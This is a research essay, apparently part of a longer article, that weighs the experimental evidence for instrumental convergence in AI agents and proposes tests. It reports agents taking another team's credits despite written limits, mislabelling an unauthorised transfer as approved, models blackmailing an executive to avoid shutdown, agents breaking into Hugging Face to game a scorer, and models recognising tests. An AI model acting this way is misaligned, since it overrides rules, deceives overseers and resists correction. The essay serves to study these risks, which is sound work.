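They also had three language models review the 86 cases. In 83, the record supported the view that the agent had taken a shortcut to get its job done. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the limits before it acted. The other three look doubtful. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had apparently followed the rules, and the checking program had misread a harmless command. No one has compared the reviewing models' judgements with human ones.

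In two runs of the cloud-credit task, two models responded differently to the same shortfall. Both agents had scaled down services and requested an extension but were still 500 credits short, and the official route was blocked. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort out the records later.

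Some agents also described their work inaccurately. In one run, for example, Gemini labelled an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent long-term planning against the user.

A small follow-up tested ways to reduce the shortcuts in the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most cases and again blocking the official route. With no other change, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three interventions each reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles, a statement of the specific limit in the prompt, and an official way for the agent to record that it was stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded well to all three, while Gemini 3 Flash still took the shortcut in three or four of its nine runs each time.

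### One task and many goals

Even so, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results do not by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. One reason is that they recorded the agents' actions but could not observe the agents' goals. An agent may take credits from another team because it has worked out that this will achieve its goal, or because training has rewarded it for finishing jobs by any available route. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts rules out some explanations but not all.

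A more basic reason is that the thesis is about many final goals, but in this experiment each task has its own goal and its own shortcut. Taking credits from another team helps keep a cloud service running, but it wouldn't help an agent hand in a data analysis on time. The results suggest that usefulness affects behaviour *within* a task. Testing for convergence would require keeping the means the same while varying the final goal.

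Some of the shortcuts are not standard examples of convergent means. Interfering with a shutdown clearly is one, but hiding notes for a future work session is more doubtful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included such cases for comparison and call them all "IC behaviours" for brevity.

The experiment does well on the first two of the four conditions for a part-by-part test, because the share of runs with a shortcut can be measured without observing a disaster. But no combination rule turns such rates into a prediction about human disempowerment. The theorems of Turner and Tarsney can't supply one, because they start from a distribution of goals, and nobody knows how to derive such a distribution from shortcut rates.

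It is also doubtful that these results would hold outside the experiments, because the tasks are short, involve no real users and have no lasting consequences. A model that won't take 500 credits without permission might behave differently with more to gain, or refuse even more firmly if the harm were greater. The tasks cover a small range of stakes compared with control over humanity, just as Koch's 1900 experiment covered too small a range of CO2 to show how absorption would change in the atmosphere.

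In the variant with the largest effect, which blocked the official route, an agent could take a shortcut only if it was able to find and use one. The 37 cases therefore also depend partly on capability, and an agent that looked obedient may just have failed to find a way round the block.

### Role-play and the suspicion of a test

Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. If a test reads like such a story, the model may continue it the way those stories usually go. Its behaviour could then reflect the stories more than what the model would do in real use.

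This worry applies especially to an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Each of 16 models acted as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. With no other way to achieve their assigned goals, Claude Opus 4 and several other models tried to blackmail him. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

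Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that scenarios like this provide little evidence about propensity, because the experimenters had closed off the alternatives and put the model under strong pressure. They compare a language model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show what the actor is like off stage.

Comparing a role-playing agent to an actor is helpful but not entirely reassuring, because an actor who plays a gangster doesn't hurt anyone, whereas a language-model agent can send real emails while playing a part. For safety, it may not matter much whether an agent resists shutdown because of its goals or because it is playing a role. The distinction matters a lot when judging the evidence for instrumental convergence, though, because if models resist only when the prompt resembles science fiction, we have no reason to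 expect the same from agents with different goals doing ordinary work.

Later training results suggest that learned patterns play a part. According to Chin, Anthropic reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in 2026 by training it on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. More recent Claude models have scored at or near zero. The stories may have replaced a bad role with a better one, or the training may have given the models values that outweigh survival. Either way, such training makes Omohundro's claim about AI drives harder to test.

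Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a separate problem that can distort results in either direction. In the blackmail experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when Claude suspected a test, so the measured rate might understate the danger.

In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply at once in the DeepMind version of the shutdown experiment, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The share was 89% among the smaller number of failures that occurred after an instruction to accept shutdown. If a model treats the shutdown message as an obstacle it is meant to get round, its behaviour doesn't show how it would respond to a real shutdown.

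Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched for such suspicions in the responses and readable reasoning from all 1,680 of their runs. They found 11 clear cases, and in ten of those the agent did not take the shortcut. This is some evidence that the tasks were realistic, but the search could only find suspicions that a model had put into words.

Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into findings of evaluation awareness. In one study, models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from a test, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. But a model can recognise a test in someone else's transcript without noticing when it is being tested itself, just as an image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

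More broadly, they argue that research on scheming is repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when several teams tried to teach apes human language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" after seeing a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

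Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on AI, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one experiment on cheating at chess, for example, the definition of a hack included any unexpected move, even one that was simply bad. They also ask whether some findings seem important only because the story around them is alarming. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert but adds that another is better, and the model goes back and forth between them. The model faces the same kind of conflict as when it is told both to finish its task and to shut down, but no one would find the dessert case frightening.

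The dessert example fits the first version of the shutdown experiment well, and the effect of clearer instructions supports it. It is less convincing for *Instrumental Choices*, a later experiment that avoids several of these faults by counting every run, comparing matched conditions and usually stating clearly what the agent may not do. An agent that takes credits after opening a document that forbids doing so is probably not just confused about which instruction takes priority.

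However, Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about theory still applies. They want researchers to say in advance what would count as evidence for scheming and what the more ordinary explanation would predict. For instrumental convergence, researchers would have to predict which means agents with a given goal should favor, and how strongly. They made no such predictions for any of these experiments. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

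### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept results obtained by cheating. This resembles the task-directed shortcuts in the experiments, on a much larger scale. But the incident can't show what caused the behaviour, because nobody ran the same agents with a scorer they couldn't influence, or without the message board they used to work together. The Decoder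 reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, which is unlikely to be clear from the record of a single incident.

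## What a comparably tested foundation for AI risk would need

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), written before most of the experiments on language-model agents, assessed how much evidence there was for misalignment and power-seeking. It found strong evidence of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the purpose. For example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

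The evidence for power-seeking was mostly theoretical. Hadshar knew of no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world, and called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She also interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptics. Several said experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

Since then, researchers have counted how often agents take forbidden shortcuts and found that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave on unrelated ones. It is also harder to say that there are no public cases, because agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face. But they seem to have done so to understand a scoring program, which is closer to specification gaming than to a bid for power.

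Hadshar suggested that evidence of power-seeking might be scarce because the systems of 2023 were not capable or goal-directed enough. This may be right, but a defender of the argument could give the same explanation every year. To test it, researchers have to measure how goal-directed each system is and say in advance how power-seeking should change as goal-directedness increases.

The whole argument for AI risk would have to meet four conditions similar to those for a part-by-part test. First, researchers have to turn "the system pursues goals" into a quantity that two laboratories could measure and agree on. Second, they have to measure it without waiting for people to lose control of an AI system, which existing experiments already do. Third, they need a rule for combining such measurements into an expected rate of some behaviour, and eventually into a probability of catastrophe. Fourth,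 values from short tests of present systems have to hold, or change in a known way, when more capable systems do longer tasks.

### How strongly a system pursues a goal

A system that fails at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

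goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model had to pick two blocks from a set of up to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, so a good estimate required several. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the team recorded its errors.

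They then simulated a builder with the model's measuring skill. The simulation added errors drawn from the model's own record to the blocks' true heights, then picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated builder reaches 17 and the real model reaches 16. The model's score is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one stage of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its skills allowed.

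This is a small combination rule that predicts the result of a whole task from separately measured skills. The models' ranking also stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score describes the model and not just one task. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They tested the models in March and April 2025 and measured only how strongly models pursue goals given in a prompt, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on goals that the system acquired in training.

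In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps pursuing a goal when irrelevant features of the task change. They asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a square on a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as we would expect if it was responding to the goal and not to a familiar layout.

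Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the agent and its goal were. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Looking inside the model matters because a system with a bad goal might behave well in a test if doing so served that goal. However, finding a square on a map is much easier than finding a goal of gaining more power, and the researchers say there is still no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

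### Which goals training produces

The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Thorstad gives another example, in which an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop as fast as possible, and then cut down the forest when placed in new surroundings.

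Hadshar considered the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, partly because every case she found was a demonstration rather than a system in real use. Behaviour alone also can't show whether an agent that collects keys has them as its goal or just follows a habit that leads to them. A wrong goal can also look like a lack of skill. For example, an image classifier that learns that tumours photographed beside a ruler are malignant will do badly on other photographs, and nobody is likely to use it.

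In more recent work on *emergent misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on narrow material such as insecure computer code. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions on other subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was trained on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%.

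A rate like this can be measured without observing a disaster, but it doesn't identify a goal. A model that recommends a reckless investment and then insults the user may not be trying to achieve anything. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. Its benchmark therefore covers eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each model with one trained on matched harmless material.

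To predict what training will do, we need to measure something beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before the narrow training, and used it to predict the model's detailed alignment scores afterward. If the method works for other models and other kinds of training, it could become the nearest thing in this field to an absorption spectrum. At present it predicts scores on a set of questions, and researchers would still have to connect those scores to goals.

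### Usefulness, restraint and capability

Arghal's team also tested whether an agent pursues a means only when it is useful. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. An agent that ignored the key should have taken each route about half the time, but this one collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

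Usefulness had a large effect, but the agent also seemed to seek keys for their own sake. An experimenter who tested only the useless key might have concluded that the agent was gathering resources for later.

The corresponding effect was much smaller in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' workplace tasks, where making a permitted shortcut useless reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points. We can't compare this directly with the fall from 100% to 17%, because the key was the only way through the door, while the workplace agents also had an official route. A good test would vary usefulness in many small steps and record how the rate of use changes, as Tyndall did when he let ethylene into his tube one measure at a time.

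We can estimate how much a rule restrains agents by comparing how often they take a shortcut when it is forbidden and when it is permitted. Permission raised the rate by 6.2 points. This probably understates the rule's effect, because most agents didn't need the shortcut while the official route was open. Blocking the official route gives them a reason to use the shortcut, but none of the eight variants both blocked that route and permitted the shortcut. Such a variant would have helped to separate the agents that held back from those that couldn't find a way to take the shortcut.

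We also don't know whether an agent holds back because of the rule or because of the harm it prevents. A rule against taking another team's credits, for example, protects people from a minor nuisance. To find out, someone would need to vary the harm while keeping the rule the same, and then do the reverse.

We know least about how these quantities change with capability. Hadshar cites a study by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was faulty, sometimes suddenly. Thorstad expects broad training to make serious misgeneralization less likely as systems improve. Both could be right, because Pan's agents had a faulty reward, while Thorstad is writing about systems that misgeneralize from a reasonable reward.

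Changes during training can be large too. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the 76 scenarios of InstrumentalEval. The later versions came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This stage might be expected to strengthen instrumental behaviour, because it trains the model directly to succeed.

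| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

If they had compared only the first and last versions, they would have missed the rise. The figures are rough, though, because two judging models agreed on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. These are also, again, written answers rather than actions.

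Here are the five candidate parts with the best current attempt at each.

| Quantity | Existing measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| How consistently a system pursues a goal | Its results compared with what its separately measured skills allow | Covers goals set in a prompt, in one simple environment |
| Which goals training produces | Rates of misaligned answers before and after narrow training | A rate does not identify a goal |
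| Response to usefulness | Use of the same means when it helps and when it doesn't | Two levels of usefulness instead of a curve |
| Restraint by other values | Use of the same shortcut when forbidden and when permitted | Minor harms only, and obedience mixed with concern for others |
| Change with capability | The same test on successive versions of a model | Written answers from one family of models, and later versions need not be more capable |

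### An experiment with planted goals

Measuring these parts would not test instrumental convergence unless somebody also varied the final goal. The following experiment would do both.

Researchers would start with one language model and train six copies to have different final goals. Five of the goals might be getting animal welfare into written advice, removing errors from reports, pleasing a particular manager, cutting electricity use, and winning customers. The sixth copy would be a control whose only goal is to format a single file by noon.

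Someone outside the team should choose the goals, because a team could produce convergence by choosing only goals that need a lot of computing. The list should include some goals that are easy to satisfy and some that are hard, since Tarsney showed that the two kinds can favour different positions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to train models with known goals. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to serve a different authority: the user, whoever grades the model's work, or OpenAI's leadership. They told the model which authority to follow, let it work among documents in which the three wanted different things, and kept only the runs that ended as that authority wished. Then they removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing the authority were its own aim, and trained it on the rewritten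 runs. Since they knew which goal they had trained into each version, they could check whether their measure detected it.

The training examples for the six agents must never show an agent gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. Otherwise the agents could just be copying those examples.

The team would also need to check that each goal had taken hold and did not affect behaviour where it shouldn't. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends measuring a trained behaviour on prompts that should trigger it and on prompts without the trigger. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that small models trained to give weight to animal suffering still answered coding and science questions normally. Comparing the agents with a copy trained on neutral material would help show whether the extra training had made them worse in general, as happens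 in emergent misalignment.

All the agents would then work in the same simulated company for a simulated month, with the same tools, colleagues and rules. They could break the rules by taking computing credits from another team or postponing their own scheduled replacement. They could also take something equally easy to get but useless to all of them, such as another team's meeting-room bookings.

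Before this, the researchers would measure four things for each agent in other environments:

- g, the share of runs in which it acts on its planted goal.
- f, the share of runs in which it finds spare credits and works out how to take them when it has permission.
- u, how much its success rate rises when the experimenters simply give it more credits.
- w(u), how often it breaks a comparable rule when doing so would raise its chance of success by u.

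A first attempt at a combination rule might be

predicted rate of taking credits = g × f × w(u).

Suppose extra credits raise the animal-welfare agent's success rate by 30 percentage points, and it breaks comparable rules for a gain of that size 20% of the time. If g is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the predicted rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. We should then see about 16 cases in 200 runs, and usually between 8 and 24. Extra credits don't help the control agent format its file. If it breaks rules for no gain 1% of the time, and g and f are the same, we should see about one case in 200 runs.

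The formula resembles the multiplication of premises in arguments such as Carlsmith's, but its inputs are observed frequencies and its answer can turn out wrong. It might well be wrong the first time, for example because an agent that cares more about its goal may also search harder for credits, in which case we couldn't treat g and f as separate. The researchers should publish their predictions before the main runs so that they can't adjust the rule to fit the results.

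### Results for and against the thesis

The thesis would gain support if most of the agents took credits or postponed their replacement much more often than they took the useless bookings, while the control agent did neither. These agents' goals have little in common, so usefulness would be the natural explanation. Support would be stronger if the rates rose with u and came close to the predictions.

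Other results would count against particular claims. If extra credits raised the success rate for only one or two of the goals, that would be evidence against Goal Realization for credits, whatever the agents chose. If credits helped almost every agent but the agents still didn't take them, Goal Realization would hold, but Goal Pursuit would fail for these agents in this environment. If each agent preferred a different means, that would suggest divergence instead of convergence.

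The control agent guards against a false positive. If it took as many credits as the others, the most likely explanation would be a habit that all the copies had inherited from the original model. High rates that the formula failed to predict would be worrying in practice and might support Goal Pursuit, but we would not understand their cause well enough to say what a new model would do.

If the rates are low, a defender could still say that the agents were not capable enough. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models, and ask defenders beforehand how they expect the rates to change.

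### From stolen credits to disempowerment

Even a complete success would predict only what happens in a simulated company. Climate scientists can add up their feedbacks because they express all of them in watts per square metre per degree. The measurements in AI risk research include a score between 0 and 1, a percentage of bad answers and a difference between two rates. They have no common unit, and no equation relates them to human disempowerment.

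Such an equation would have to include what happens after an agent gets something it shouldn't have. Extra computing power might help it get still more, much as warming adds water vapour to the air, which causes more warming. If each gain led to another k times as large, the total would be 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. That is about 1.7 times the first gain when k is 0.4 and ten times when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

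This formula is only an illustration, since real gains would not keep to a fixed ratio, but it shows what we would need to know. The value of k depends on the agent and on the people and other AI systems around it. If people notice the first theft and close the account, k is near zero. Nobody has measured anything like k, and we can't work out from a rate of shortcuts, however accurate, whether the thefts would add up to much.

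The transfer problem is at least as hard. Researchers could start by fitting the rule to older models and using it to predict how newer ones will behave before testing them. If the predictions held for several generations in a row, that would be a good reason to trust the rule for the next. But no one can safely test an agent across the whole range of power it might one day have, as spectroscopists could test gases across the whole range of pressures found in the atmosphere.

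An agent might also behave well for as long as it expects to lose a fight with people, and stop when it expects to win. Tests with small stakes would then keep giving reassuring results without showing how the agent would behave once it expected to win. Cloud feedback poses a milder version of this problem, because the pattern of warming in recent decades may be a poor guide to the long run. Climate scientists can at least study warm periods from the distant past, but AI researchers have no earlier case of a civilisation handing work to machines more capable than itself.

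### Is the demand fair?

In online debates, sceptics often say that AI risk lacks the experimentally confirmed equations behind other warnings. Physicists could use such equations to check whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and there were such equations for the greenhouse effect too. The sceptics say that arguments about superintelligence rely on analogy and intuition, and that people can't even agree on what intelligence is.

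This is largely right about the present state of the argument, but it overstates how much validated equations guarantee. Ångström had good physics and a real measurement, yet he misled most experts for half a century. AI researchers also don't need an agreed definition of intelligence. They can measure how often an agent takes credits without one, just as Tyndall measured absorption without knowing what happens inside a molecule.

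El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and argues that claims of existential risk from AI have no empirical support. He divides risks into observable ones, such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies, and speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He thinks attention to the speculative risks distracts governments from the observable harms.

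Governments do have limited attention, and Thorstad makes a related point about money and effort that could go to poverty, global health or climate change. But El Louadi's division would have put global warming in the speculative group in 1896, when nobody had observed it, even though Arrhenius was right to expect it. The lack of a disaster is evidence against Bostrom's argument only if we should have seen one by now, and his argument is about systems far more capable than any that existed when El Louadi was writing.

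Defenders of the AI argument point out that the greenhouse effect was already science before anyone saw the planet warm, and that Einstein predicted gravitational waves about a century before anyone detected them. These are good answers to people who think we can't predict what has never happened. But the parts of the AI argument still need testing, because people had tested much of the physics behind both predictions in other ways. General relativity, for instance, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

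Smoking seems a better precedent for acting without a tested mechanism. In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States found that people with lung cancer were much more likely to have smoked heavily than people without it. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and warnings on cigarette packets soon followed. Scientists knew by then that tobacco smoke contained carcinogens, but they did not show until 1996 that one of them damages a tumour-suppressing gene at the points where lung tumours often have mutations.

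This comparison is limited because thousands of people had already died, and researchers could count the deaths and compare smokers with non-smokers. The case against smoking therefore supports acting on good evidence of harm before the mechanism is fully understood. The mechanism for AI disempowerment is also not fully understood, but there are no cases to count.

Research on smoking may be a better model for studying smaller harms. Companies could record every time an agent in real use takes something without permission or bypasses a control, and investigators could check whether this happens more often when agents work for longer or with less supervision. This would provide evidence about outcomes without requiring a theory of goals, but it wouldn't establish whether small harms would lead to a catastrophe.

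One of the researchers Hadshar interviewed said that very smart people object that the evidence for AI risk is weaker than what we normally require for expensive policies, and agreed with them about the evidence. It seems to me wrong to stop there, because policies differ so much in cost.

A worldwide ban on advanced AI would need much stronger evidence than a rule that developers must test their agents and publish the results. It is fair to demand tested parts from anyone who claims to be confident that AI will, or won't, seek power catastrophically. It is unfair to demand them before taking any precautions, because some precautions are cheap and some would produce the missing evidence. Nor should anyone ask for more than the parts of the greenhouse mechanism provided, which was the direction of the effect and a rough size, with a wide range.

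### Tests that models recognise, and models that change

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, so a low rate of bad behaviour could mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. This makes a strict part-by-part standard harder to meet for AI risk than for the greenhouse mechanism, because CO2 absorbs the same amount of infrared whether or not anyone is measuring it.

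The best response is to measure the error. Researchers could plant a harmful goal in a model, run tests that range from obviously artificial to almost indistinguishable from real work, and record how often each one misses the goal. They could then judge how far to trust a similar test that finds no harmful goal in an ordinary model, much as Feldman's team used balloon data to remove the effect of the weather. Records of ordinary use would provide a further check.

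Disguising tests would not work against a model that could still recognise them. We could learn little from its behaviour alone and would depend on methods for reading its internal activity, which are still at the stage of finding squares on a grid.

The other difficulty is that developers replace or retrain their models every few months, so a careful measurement could be out of date before anyone publishes it. The absorption spectrum of CO2, by contrast, has not changed since Tyndall's time. Alparslan and colleagues saw the rate of instrumental answers nearly double and then fall below its starting point during a single model's training.

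But a relation between quantities can still hold when their values change. Physicists can use the HITRAN database for air at any height because it includes how spectral lines change with temperature and pressure. Similarly, if a rule such as g × f × w(u) held for many models, researchers could keep the rule and measure its parts again for each new model.

AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists, who have only one Earth. They can copy a model, run it thousands of times and change one thing while keeping the rest fixed. Outside researchers need access to the intermediate versions of a model to do this at every stage of training. Alparslan and colleagues could study OLMo-3 this way because its developers had released those versions.
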